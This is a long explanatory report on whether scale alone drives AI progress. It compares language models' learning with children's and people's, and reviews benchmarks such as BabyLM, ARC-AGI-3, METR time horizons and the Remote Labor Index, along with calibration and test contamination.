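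Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models, and there are good reasons for doubt. Developers of open models can train on answers written by stronger closed ones, so open models may gain ability without better pretraining or as much reinforcement learning. The overall frontier, which closed models lead, has also moved faster, at 16.6 points a year by Epoch AI's estimate. From 2023 to late 2025, nearly all of OpenAI's progress came at an almost constant loss, and in 2026 the loss fell quickly, which doesn't look like a steady half-and-half split.

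### Two accelerations

Improvements in test scores and in loss have sped up at different times. Epoch AI examined 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025 and found that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose by 8.3 points a year before April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year afterwards. The interval for the ratio between the two rates is 1.3 to 3.1. Progress on METR's measure, which is based on the length of tasks a model can complete, also sped up in 2024.

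Epoch AI connects the change with reasoning models, but OpenAI released the first of these, o1-preview, in September 2024, five months after the estimated turning point. The gap is probably due to the method, which requires the two lines to meet. If scores jumped when reasoning models appeared, this requirement would shift the meeting point to an earlier date.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) avoids this problem by fitting separate lines to reasoning and other models. On three of four measures, reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Those three focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where programs can check answers. The fourth, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code without outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such tasks, although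 WeirdML had only about a year of results from before reasoning models. So the speed-up may be narrower than the overall index implies.

In a recent post in the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2024) notes that the 2024 speed-up came from OpenAI's models. Progress in Anthropic's models did not speed up that year, but its pace roughly doubled in late 2025. nostalgebraist asks whether this second change might come from Anthropic adopting large-scale reinforcement learning a year later, rather than from AI agents helping with AI research, as many people believe. That would fit the evidence from OpenAI, where the same change happened before coding agents were good enough to explain it.

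OpenAI's loss improved faster in 2026, but neither the ECI nor METR's own index shows a matching break. Benchmark scores depend both on how well models predict text and on how effectively they use long written reasoning to solve problems. In a research note of 5 December, METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich hypothesized that models improved mainly by using reasoning better from 2023 to 2025, and that OpenAI's models improved more through prediction in 2026, so benchmark scores kept rising at a similar rate. The benchmark trend may already be changing, since Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, above the earlier trend for reasoning models.

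### Which claim does the record support?

Recent progress is hard to reconcile with the claim that scale alone is enough. Scaling was working when OpenAI built GPT-4.5, but reinforcement learning and test-time compute gave a larger improvement to models that were worse at predicting text. Even the fall in loss in 2026 is weak evidence for scale alone, because better methods and better data also lower the loss. If gw is right about Spud, that fall came from two years of research as well as from more computation.

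The record best fits the view that current methods are enough if developers scale all of them. Scaling pretraining, reinforcement learning or test-time compute has improved results in each case, and the fastest progress has come from combining them. It is still unclear whether the combination would reach superintelligence, especially since the clearest gains are in subjects with checkable answers.

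People who think language models need further ideas can also cite this record. Large-scale reinforcement learning on checkable problems did more than any other change to raise scores in the two years after 2023, and someone who insisted in 2023 that scaling existing methods would be enough would not have foreseen it.

A better test, which Raschka suggests, would plot loss against training computation instead of release date. If the points for 2026 lay on the same curve as those for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, scale would explain the improvement. If they fell well below it, better methods would explain much of the improvement. OpenAI has published the losses but not the computation, so outsiders can't yet draw that graph.

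## How does learning from text compare with human learning?

Children learn to talk from far fewer words than any large language model does. *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) estimates that a child hears about a million words a month in a talkative home and about 100,000 in a home with little talk. Reading two or three books a week adds roughly 10 million words a year. The table compares Frank's totals with DeepSeek-V4's 33 trillion training tokens, or about 25 trillion words if a token averages three-quarters of a word.

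| Person | Words so far | DeepSeek-V4's text as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year-old, little talk at home | 6 million | 4 million |
| Five-year-old, much talk at home | 60 million | 400,000 |
| 20-year-old, little talk, no reading | 30 million | 800,000 |
| 20-year-old, much talk and reading | 400 million | 60,000 |

These ratios exaggerate the model's inefficiency, because it learns much more than how to talk. Its training text covers contract law, organic chemistry and dozens of languages, and no 20-year-old has learned all that from 400 million words. Frank adds that children usually get simple tests with an adult's help, while models get hard reasoning problems. But adults can pass most of the tests that models are given, so Frank expects a large gap to remain even with fairer tests. The gap is also far too large for known improvements in training to close, since the best method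 that Kim and colleagues found helped about as much as having five times as much text.

Frank suggests that people may learn more from each word because evolution has prepared their brains, because their senses connect words to things, or because other people talk with them and adjust to their level of understanding.

### A hundred million words

The BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023, limits models to 100 million words of training text, or 10 million in a smaller division. According to The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge*, a person might encounter 100 million words in their first 13 years. The main grammar test, BLiMP, consists of pairs such as "The keys are on the table" and "The keys is on the table". A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

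In *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) compare the best models from the first three rounds and related studies. The top scorer, GPT-BERT, got 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million, while individual people get about 90%. GPT-BERT learns both by filling in gaps and by predicting the next token. The best model that only predicted the next token got 75% after training on 100 million words.

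Models have more trouble with rarer constructions. To turn "The boy who is smiling can run" into a question, an English speaker moves "can", although "is" comes first. The rule depends on the structure of the sentence rather than the order of the words. Children have mastered this sort of grammar by about five, after hearing roughly 50 million words. Models trained on that many words barely beat chance at forming questions. Chomsky argued that children must be born with constraints on which grammars they consider, because the sentences they hear fit many grammars. Bazin and colleagues conclude that the BabyLM results neither prove Chomsky right nor, despite some researchers' claims, refute him.

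Surprisingly, models trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children scored the same on BLiMP as models trained on as many words of Wikipedia. Bazin and colleagues take this as a sign that children and language models learn differently. The result is weaker evidence against Frank's point about social interaction, because a transcript leaves out pointing, shared attention and the child's own part in steering the conversation.

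The third round tested interaction more directly by letting small models learn from a larger model's feedback. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that these models generally did worse than those trained on ordinary text. Many teams presented text in a planned order, such as from simple to complex, but the most effective entries changed the training objective or the architecture. Even so, no entry limited to 100 million words beat the previous year's winner overall.

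The organisers also wanted to test models with prompts instead of training them further for each task, but they dropped the idea because models trained on so little text can't reliably learn from examples in a prompt. Olsson and colleagues had found that induction heads, which support this ability, appear only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. That is roughly five to ten times as many words as a well-read 20-year-old has encountered, yet a young child can pick up a new game from a few rounds.

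The fourth round, in 2026, added Dutch and Chinese (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, 2026). *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the public standings as of 8 September for models trained on 10 million words of English. The leading model was developed by Qiushi Engine, an AI system from Zhejiang University that reads the literature and designs and runs experiments on its own. The model scored 42.25 points, slightly ahead of the best outside entry at 41.80.

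The leading models scored 67% to 73% on BLiMP, a test of grammar, but only 36% to 41% on everyday physical knowledge, where guessing gives 37.5%. They also did poorly at keeping track of objects that move between boxes. So a model trained on ten million words learns a good deal of grammar but almost nothing about how everyday objects behave, which small children learn mostly by handling them.

### What a child sees

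Yann LeCun, who spent 12 years as Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks text can never supply this kind of knowledge. IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) sets out the calculation he gave in an interview that circulated in November 2026. He compares the text available to a language model with what a child sees by the age of four:

text: 20 to 30 trillion tokens × 3 bytes = 60 to 90 terabytes

sight: 16,000 waking hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes = 115 terabytes

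LeCun estimates that a four-year-old has received about 100 terabytes of data through the eyes alone, roughly as much as the largest models get from nearly all the public text on the internet. He concludes that AI can't reach human level by training on text alone and has to learn how the real world works. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that he made a similar case in Paris in July while promoting AMI, his new company, which builds models of the physical world.

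The result of the calculation depends heavily on its assumptions. In 2024, LeCun said that a four-year-old had seen 50 times as much data as the biggest language models (The Next Web, 2024). At the time, he assumed that each of the two million optic nerve fibres carried 10 bytes a second, but he now assumes one. Training sets have also grown. If the totals are now about equal, the amount of data can't explain why a child can do things a model can't, so the argument has to rest on the kind of data.

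Raw bytes are also a poor measure of information. A model with a loss of 1.8 per token could compress each token to about 2.6 bits, instead of the 24 bits LeCun counts, so 30 trillion tokens would shrink to roughly 10 terabytes. What a child sees is also repetitive, since a bedroom wall barely changes from one second to the next, but nobody has measured how far the signal in the optic nerve could be compressed. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated in 2024 that human behaviour, from typing to solving a Rubik's cube, expresses only about 10 bits a second. At that rate, 16,000 hours come to 72 megabytes, which is over a million times smaller than LeCun's figure for a child. Behaviour doesn't measure what a child learns, but the size of the gap shows that the comparison depends on what is counted.

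Blind children are a harder problem for an argument based on sight. Erin Campbell and colleagues found in 2024 that 40 children blind from birth were on average about half a year behind sighted children in vocabulary, though this varied widely, and that they used the same kinds of words. In the 1980s, Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied a blind girl who had her own meaning for "look". When told to look up, she raised her hands and kept her head still, whereas sighted children wearing blindfolds tilted their faces upwards. Blind people also grow up to reason as well as anyone else, without the 115 terabytes of visual data that LeCun cites.

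Blind children still touch, hear and move around. Their success in learning shows that people don't need vast amounts of visual data, but not that text alone would be enough. It also doesn't refute LeCun's broader point that much of what people know about the physical world never gets written down. That point applies less to models that also train on images and video.

### What evolution supplies

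Evolution gives children a head start in learning. Newborns prefer to look at shapes arranged like a face, for example, and some psychologists think infants are born with basic expectations about objects and other people. Some AI researchers therefore compare pretraining to evolution as well as to childhood, which makes training on trillions of tokens seem less excessive.

Evolution is only partly comparable to training on text, because the genome is too small to store anything like the contents of a library. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters, each worth two bits, so it holds less than 800 megabytes, and only part of that concerns the brain. The weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up about 810 gigabytes at the usual precision, roughly a thousand times as much. Evolution could still have supplied a better way of learning, which would make it harder to match people by adding text to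 an unchanged method.

Comparisons of human and machine learning can easily leave out people's prior experience. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, contrasts the 50 hours of supervised practice that Florida requires of learner drivers with the more than 200 million miles driven by Waymo's cars. But 50 hours is the wrong figure to compare, because the learner has also had 16 years of practice at seeing, moving and guessing what other people will do. Even with those years included, the learner has needed far less experience than Waymo's system.

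### Sixty-one hours from one child

In a 2024 *Science* study, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues tested how much an ordinary learning method could learn from a child's experience. They used 61 hours of video from a head-mounted camera that a boy in Australia wore at various times between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The video covered about 1% of his waking hours. They paired still frames with transcripts of what people were saying to him at the time, then trained a network to give high similarity scores to frames and words that occurred together and low scores to mismatched ones.

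The network then had to pick which of four frames from the boy's video matched a word, such as "ball". It was right 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, scored 67%. Vong's network scored only 35% on photographs of objects against a plain background, which looked quite different from the video.

The network had no built-in knowledge of objects or grammar, so some early word learning evidently requires neither. According to Science News' *How do babies learn words?*, most of the frames that went with "hand" came from the beach, and the network confused "hand" with "sand". Matching words to still pictures is also much simpler than understanding a sentence.

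Results are mixed on whether models learn language as children do, and a model that matches a child's pace can still learn differently. *Нейросеть обучили по аудиозаписям тысячи дней из языковой среды младенцев* (Кузнецова–Фантони, 2026) reports that the vocabulary of a network trained on audio recordings of infants' surroundings grew at the same pace as real children's. But *Architecture- and data-constrained LLMs don't produce childlike language* describes an experiment that restricted both GPT-2 and its data to imitate a child's limits, to see whether the model would make the mistakes children make on the way to adult speech, and found that it didn't.

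### Language and thought in the brain

Neuroscience offers a different reason to doubt that language leads to intelligence. In "Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought" (2024), Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson argued that the brain handles language and thought largely separately. A set of areas, usually in the left frontal and temporal lobes, becomes active when people read, listen or speak, but responds little or not at all when they do arithmetic, solve logic puzzles or work out what a computer program does.

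Brain damage provides stronger evidence, because it shows what people can do without those areas. Rosemary Varley and colleagues studied three men in 2005 who had lost most of their grammar after damage to the left side of the brain. They had great difficulty working out who did what to whom in a sentence, yet they could still do arithmetic, including problems with brackets, where the order of operations matters. Other patients with severe language loss can play chess or reason about causes. Conversely, some people with intellectual disabilities speak fluently.

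Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova and colleagues applied this distinction to AI in "Dissociating language and thought in large language models", first posted in 2023. They call command of a language's rules and patterns formal competence. Functional competence is the ability to use language to do things in the world, which also requires reasoning, knowledge, keeping track of a situation and understanding other people. They judged that the models of the time had nearly mastered formal competence but were patchy at functional competence, which they expected would need either special training or separate components. Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems has since become a standard form of special training.

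Benjamin Riley drew a stronger conclusion from Fedorenko's work in "Large Language Mistake", a 2025 essay for The Verge. He argued that building ever better models of language won't produce intelligence, because language isn't intelligence. But the patients' ability to think without language doesn't show that a system trained on language can't think. That would follow only if such a system could learn nothing except what the brain's language areas do, but its training text, as Kearns pointed out, is a product of human thinking in general.

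Comparisons between models and brain recordings give this reply some support. Researchers have people listen to or read sentences in a scanner, then test how well a model's internal activity for the same sentences predicts the brain's response. In 2021, Martin Schrimpf and colleagues found that the best models could predict nearly all of the predictable part of the response in some datasets. Eghbal Hosseini and colleagues later found that GPT-2 predicts brain responses about as well as it ever will after training on 100 million words, which is within the range of how much language humans encounter.

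In "From Language to Cognition" (2025), Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues tracked models of eight sizes through training on 300 billion tokens. The models' match with the brain's language areas rose early, along with their formal competence (knowledge of linguistic rules), and then levelled off. Their functional competence, which includes world knowledge and reasoning, kept improving. If the models were only copying what the language areas do, there would be little reason for this improvement to continue after the match levelled off, so the models were evidently learning something else from the extra text.

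These scores can be high because of how the test is designed. Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues reanalysed three of the standard datasets in 2024 and found that a trivial feature, which recorded only how close together in time two brain scans were, could outscore language models when the data were split in the usual way. In 2025, Andrea de Varda and colleagues compared behaviour instead and found that, on seven kinds of problem, the ones that took people longer also took reasoning models more tokens. This suggests that similar problems are difficult for both, but not that both solve them in the same way.

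### Learning after training

People keep learning throughout their lives, whereas a model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it. After six months in a job, an employee has picked up hundreds of small things that nobody wrote down. A model can learn within a conversation, but it starts the next one with the same weights. Henry Molaison, who lost the ability to form new lasting memories of events after brain surgery in 1953, was in a somewhat similar position. He could hold a conversation and remember his youth, but he could not remember what he had done that morning.

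The usual remedy is software that saves notes from earlier sessions outside the model and puts the relevant ones back into the context window. This works well for facts, such as a customer's address or the cause of last week's bug. It works less well for skills, because reading a page of notes on the violin doesn't teach anyone to play it, and the notes have to share the context window with everything else in it.

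Further training would put the new knowledge into the weights, but it tends to damage what was there before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. This can happen even in a network with three weights that answers question A with w₁ + w₂ and question B with w₂ + w₃. The right answers are 1 for A and 2 for B, and the weights start at 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the network already gets A right. If developers train it only on B, gradient descent raises w₂ and w₃ equally, to 1.25 and 0.75. The network then answers B correctly but gives 1.75 for A. Training on A and B together would have found weights that answer both correctly, such as 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. Developers therefore mix old data with new, but repeating enough of the old data every time a model learns something takes a lot of computation.

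Another approach is to change fewer weights. Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta tested this in October 2025 with a model that has a large bank of memory slots, of which each token uses only a few. They updated only the slots that the new facts used much more than ordinary text did. After the model learned the new facts, its score on an older set of questions fell by 11%, compared with 89% after ordinary training on the same facts.

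A model can also serve as its own teacher, as in Chen and colleagues' work on conversations. In "Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning" (January 2026), Idan Shenfeld and colleagues used two copies of a model and gave only the teaching copy a worked example in its prompt. The learning copy writes the answers used in training, which keeps the training closer to what the model already does. The model learned new skills better than with ordinary training on examples and forgot much less. It could also learn several skills in sequence without losing the earlier ones. In effect, the method turns what a model has learned from its context into a lasting change in its weights.

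In December 2025, Arnuv Tandon and colleagues let a model adjust some of its weights while it processed a long text. As texts grew to 128,000 tokens, its predictions improved as much as those of a model with full attention, and it ran 2.7 times faster. But it was much worse at retrieving one exact detail, just as a person might struggle to recall one from a long novel.

*An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (Belova, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) proposes using many small specialist models, which would partly avoid the problem. A hospital could then replace its medical model without retraining the rest of the system. This would make updates cheaper, but a specialist model still wouldn't learn from its own work unless someone trained it again.

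These experiments make catastrophic forgetting look less like a fundamental barrier, although they cover only a few skills or sets of facts, not months of varied work. A reliable way to keep learning would give models an advantage over people. A surgeon who has spent ten years learning an operation has to teach each student separately, while a developer could copy the updated weights to every machine that runs the model.

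## Which human abilities do language models still lack?

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-5 on ten human abilities, each worth ten points. It scored zero for storing long-term memories. Their framework counts a system as AGI if it matches a well-educated adult in both the range and the level of its abilities. The ten abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which test scores tend to rise and fall together.

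| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predicting what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding a connected text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solving problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Working out an unstated rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Updating a list of digits after several operations | 2 | 4 |
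| Long-term memory storage | Repeating a short text exactly after a delay | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling facts without inventing any | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Noticing what is missing from a picture | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Keeping a musical beat | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reacting quickly to a simple signal | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

These scores are now history. The website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed no newer model in August 2026.

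The total also hides a lot. A system with 5.7 points for every ability would have the same total as GPT-5, which had full marks for mathematics and none for storing memories. Adding up points lets any strength make up for any weakness. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) instead uses a family of averages that can limit this:

M(p) = [(x₁^p + x₂^p + … + x₁₀^p) / 10]^(1/p)

Each x is the score for one ability, as a fraction of 1. With p = 1, this is the ordinary average, 57% for GPT-5 and 27% for GPT-4. With p = 0.5, low scores count for more, and the results fall to 49% and 15%. As p approaches zero, a single score of zero makes the whole result approach zero. Averaging over a range of values of p gives GPT-5 about 24%. The choice among these results depends on how far a skill such as calculus can make up for having no memory, so none of them is the single correct number.

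According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), the framework tests breadth across the ten abilities but doesn't require a system to cope with unfamiliar conditions or to work on its own, so a system could score 100% and still be unable to do either.

### Learning the rules of an unfamiliar game

The best-known tests of learning from few examples are the ARC-AGI series, which the researcher François Chollet began in 2019. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after some change, such as every shape falling to the bottom. The solver has to work out the change and apply it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the hidden puzzles of the first version.

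Language models were very bad at this for years. According to *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o only 5% in 2024. That December, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with puzzles that combine several rules. People averaged 60% and o3 only 4%, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. By November 2026, ARC Prize's results page listed a score of 95.8% for GPT-6.2.

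ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small games. Each turn, the player receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and a list of legal actions, but no rules or goal. The player has to experiment to learn what the actions do and what counts as winning. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation first tested about 500 members of the public. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions used by the people who completed it. A system scores 100% if it completes every level in no more actions than the baseline.

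People solved every game, though not everyone who tried a game solved it. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes one game in which only 2 of 12 players finished all six levels. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games, so a score of 100% is well above ordinary human performance.

No leading model scored even 1% on ARC-AGI-3 when it launched. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that the test's creators took this as a measure of how far AI was from human adaptability. Less than six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%. ARC Prize had expected AI to need far more exploration than people even when it solved a game, but in one run Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. But the 99.9% run cost $18,817, while a human tester cost about $13 per game attempted,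 plus $5 per game completed.

### Memory supplied from outside

Astra's best score under ARC Prize's standard setup was 62.7%. It reached 99.9% with a different harness, the software that passes text between the model and the game and determines how much of the past the model receives.

OpenAI had noticed the problem in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol was doing badly. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. The model could still read its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out much of the game again at every turn. OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise old text instead of dropping it.

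Zeng, Wang and colleagues went further in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* with a harness called Schema, which has the model write the rules of each game as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. The table shows how much the setup affects performance when a model's weights stay the same.

| Model | Games | Setup | Score |
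|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | Standard | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | Reasoning kept, old text summarised | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | Schema | 95.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | Reasoning kept, old text summarised | 99.9% |

Schema's score is slightly inflated because it reran games that went badly and kept the better result. Even so, what looked in March like an inability to learn was mostly the model's failure to retain what it had just learned.

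The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet accepts OpenAI's settings as fair because they are available to all users and were not developed for this test. However, ARC Prize thinks that a future AGI should manage with the standard harness. The newest models come closer to this, with standard scores of 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

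Summaries and notes help a model through one game, but they don't make it better at the next. Hendrycks and colleagues use "long-term memory" to mean retaining things from experience, for example being able to apply a correction weeks later without a reminder. A model that can consult stored notes during a test may score well on this even though its weights haven't changed.

### Long tasks and paid work

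A model that makes few mistakes per hour may still fail at a job that takes a week. METR measures this by timing skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and estimating how long a task takes people when a model succeeds at it half the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's collection. Adding harder tasks is expensive. At METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost $8,000.

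Half is also a low success rate for work that nobody checks. In 2025 Toby Ord suggested a simple model in which an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake at every moment of a task. If h is the length at which it succeeds half the time, its chance of completing a task of length t is

P = 2^(−t/h)

If an agent succeeds half the time on 12-hour tasks (h = 12 hours), the formula gives it an 80% success rate on tasks of 3.9 hours, 90% on tasks of 1.8 hours and 99% on tasks of 10 minutes. Success fell faster with task length in METR's original measurements, where the 80% length was about a fifth of the half-success length. The formula doesn't apply to an agent that can catch and repair its own mistakes. A program that checks proofs lets an agent do this, which is probably one reason Fable 5.2 could work for 30 hours on Fermat's Last Theorem, but few office jobs have a program that can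 check the work.

The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI agents can do paid freelance work. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025 with 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, including architectural drawings, animated videos, games and data analysis. The projects had taken the freelancers 29 hours on average. An agent receives the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's. The agent succeeds only if a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

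The best agent matched the human freelancer's work on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both GPT-6 Astra and its own Claude Opus 5.5. The human level is 100% by definition, which slightly overstates the gap because a second freelancer wouldn't match the first every time.

Many of the early failures were basic. Mazeika and colleagues found poor quality in about 46% of the rejected work, missing or incomplete parts in 36%, and corrupt or unusable files in 18%, with some projects having several faults. One agent delivered a few seconds of video instead of several minutes, and some designs showed a house whose appearance changed from one view to the next. These figures are for agents from 2025, and newer ones may fail differently. However, a perfect score on a game can still reveal little about how well an agent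 will do a job. Astra plays unfamiliar games more efficiently than most people, but about four-fifths of its freelance projects fell short of a professional's.

### Space and physical intuition

ARC-AGI-3 is a weak test of sight, because the model receives every frame as text. Jihan Yang and colleagues tested spatial ability more directly in December 2024 with VSI-Bench, a set of more than 5,000 questions about videos of rooms. A model might have to estimate the distance between a table and a sofa, or decide whether the stove would be to the left of someone facing the fridge. People scored 79%, 33 points more than the best model. Their lead was largest on questions about layout and much smaller on measurements, since people are not very good at judging them by eye.

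In November 2025, a group including some of the same researchers raised a model's score on VSI-Bench by about 30 points by training it on 590,000 spatial examples. The model still did badly at remembering and counting objects across hours of video, and the researchers concluded that scale alone would not be enough. That month, members of the group also found that a model could answer a good share of the questions without the video by learning which answers were common, so part of any gain on VSI-Bench might not reflect better spatial reasoning.

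In June 2025, Florian Bordes and colleagues at Meta tested the physical intuition of people and models with IntPhys 2, a set of realistic animations in which objects behave either normally or impossibly, for example by vanishing behind a screen or passing through a wall. People could almost always tell which was which, while most models did no better than guessing.

Both tests are older than the current models, so they can't show how large the gap is now. But they suggest it was wider than the gap in mathematics, where GPT-5 had scored full marks by 2025.

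### Knowing when an answer is wrong

Researchers test whether a model can recognise its own errors by asking for its confidence along with each answer. They then group answers by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share it got right:

calibration error = √[Σ (share of answers in the group) × (share right − confidence)²]

Calibration error measures the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A model that is 90% confident in every answer and gets 15% right has an error of 75%. Most of the first models to take Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 very hard academic questions, had errors above 70%. These figures overstate the problem because the exam's creators rejected questions that leading models could answer, so even a model with sensible confidence overall would look overconfident on the remaining questions. In experiments in the 1970s, people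 were also often wrong about general-knowledge answers they considered practically certain.

Adam Kalai and colleagues argued in September 2025 that ordinary scoring makes this worse. If a right answer earns a point and everything else earns nothing, a model scores best by always guessing. OpenAI illustrated this with two of its models on a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered nearly everything, getting 24% right and 75% wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer the other 52%. By the usual score, o4-mini is slightly better. If each wrong answer lost a point, o4-mini would score −51 per 100 questions and GPT-5-thinking-mini would score −4.

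Developers seem able to train models to decline to answer, and models' failure to do so has more to do with what developers reward than with model size. This training is harder when nobody can easily tell a right answer from a wrong one, as with a forecast or a business plan.

### Do better scores mean broader ability?

MMLU, the exam in 57 subjects, followed the same pattern as the ARC tests. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, compared with the exam's own estimate of about 90% for human specialists. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023. Lee notes that companies have since stopped reporting the score, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors and a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93%. On Humanity's Last Exam, the best score rose from 13.4% in early 2025 to 44.7% by April 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concludes that progress is outpacing the tests meant to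 measure it, and that doubts about the tests' reliability are growing.

One reason to doubt test scores is contamination, which happens when test questions end up in the training text, so a model can recite answers instead of working them out. Kearns also cites experiments in which scores shifted sharply when the names in an arithmetic problem were changed or a question was rephrased. Keeping test questions hidden protects against recitation, but developers can still train a model for a type of question. For instance, OpenAI trained o3 on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles.

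A new version of a test is a good check on whether a model's skill is general, because developers haven't had time to prepare for it. The skill behind the early ARC results seems narrow on this check. In December 2024 o3 scored up to 87.5% on the first version, and a few months later it scored 4% on the second. In July 2026 GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on the second version, which uses grid puzzles, and 7.8% on the third, which uses games. Part of GPT-5.6's drop came from the harness, but a person who could solve the puzzles would not have done so badly at the games.

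On the other hand, models have caught up faster with each version of ARC Prize's test, taking about five years with the first and less than six months with the third. This may be because they were trained for one kind of puzzle after another, or because they have a broader ability that makes each new kind easier to learn. ARC Prize says the results are meaningful progress but not AGI, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals and the real world often has neither. It plans a fourth version for early 2027 to test whether systems can come up with new ideas.

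A deeper doubt is whether a test measures the ability it claims to measure, which psychologists call construct validity. A model's score on tax questions, for example, matters mainly as evidence of whether it can do someone's taxes. The Remote Labor Index has an advantage because its tasks are the work itself, but it still leaves out meetings, vague instructions that change halfway through, and colleagues who disagree about whether the result is good.

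### Which gaps are closing, and why

Language models are now nearly as good as people at learning the rules of small, closed games, and they are catching up quickly on self-contained freelance work. They have become better at declining to answer where developers reward it. Published comparisons of physical intuition in models and people are too old to establish a trend. Lasting memory has changed least, since progress has come mostly from software that stores text outside the model.

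It is much harder to work out how much of this came from scale. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 under the standard setup rose from about 0.5% to 81.2% in eight months. That rise must come mainly from better models, but laboratories changed their pretraining and reinforcement learning over the same period. The same problem applies to the jump in the Remote Labor Index, where the tools around the models probably improved too.

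The clearest evidence that methods matter comes from small systems. Faisal reports that a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.7% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard, many times the score of the far larger o3 at the benchmark's launch. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.6% on ARC-AGI-3 with a compressed open-weight model running on a single graphics card. The system saved reusable scripts, confirmed rules and rejected guesses in files, and did not train on the test games. Frieder credits the combination of many design choices, not any single one. But the model had 176 billion parameters before compression, and a much smaller model such as GPT-2 would have made little use of the same files.

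Kearns tried to separate language models' size from their abilities statistically. Psychologists have a method for finding a few underlying abilities behind many test scores, but it works poorly on language models because the main "ability" it finds mostly reflects the number of parameters. Kearns therefore built a statistical model in which size is one influence on several abilities, and test scores measure those abilities imperfectly. It predicted scores on unfamiliar tests better than existing methods based on scaling laws. However, it requires the size of each language model, which the companies with the strongest models rarely disclose.

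## Can a model trained on human text surpass the people who wrote it?

Human performance is the target in most of these tests, but it might also be a limit. A model that predicted human text perfectly would write as people do, mistakes included, so it is hard to see how it could surpass them.

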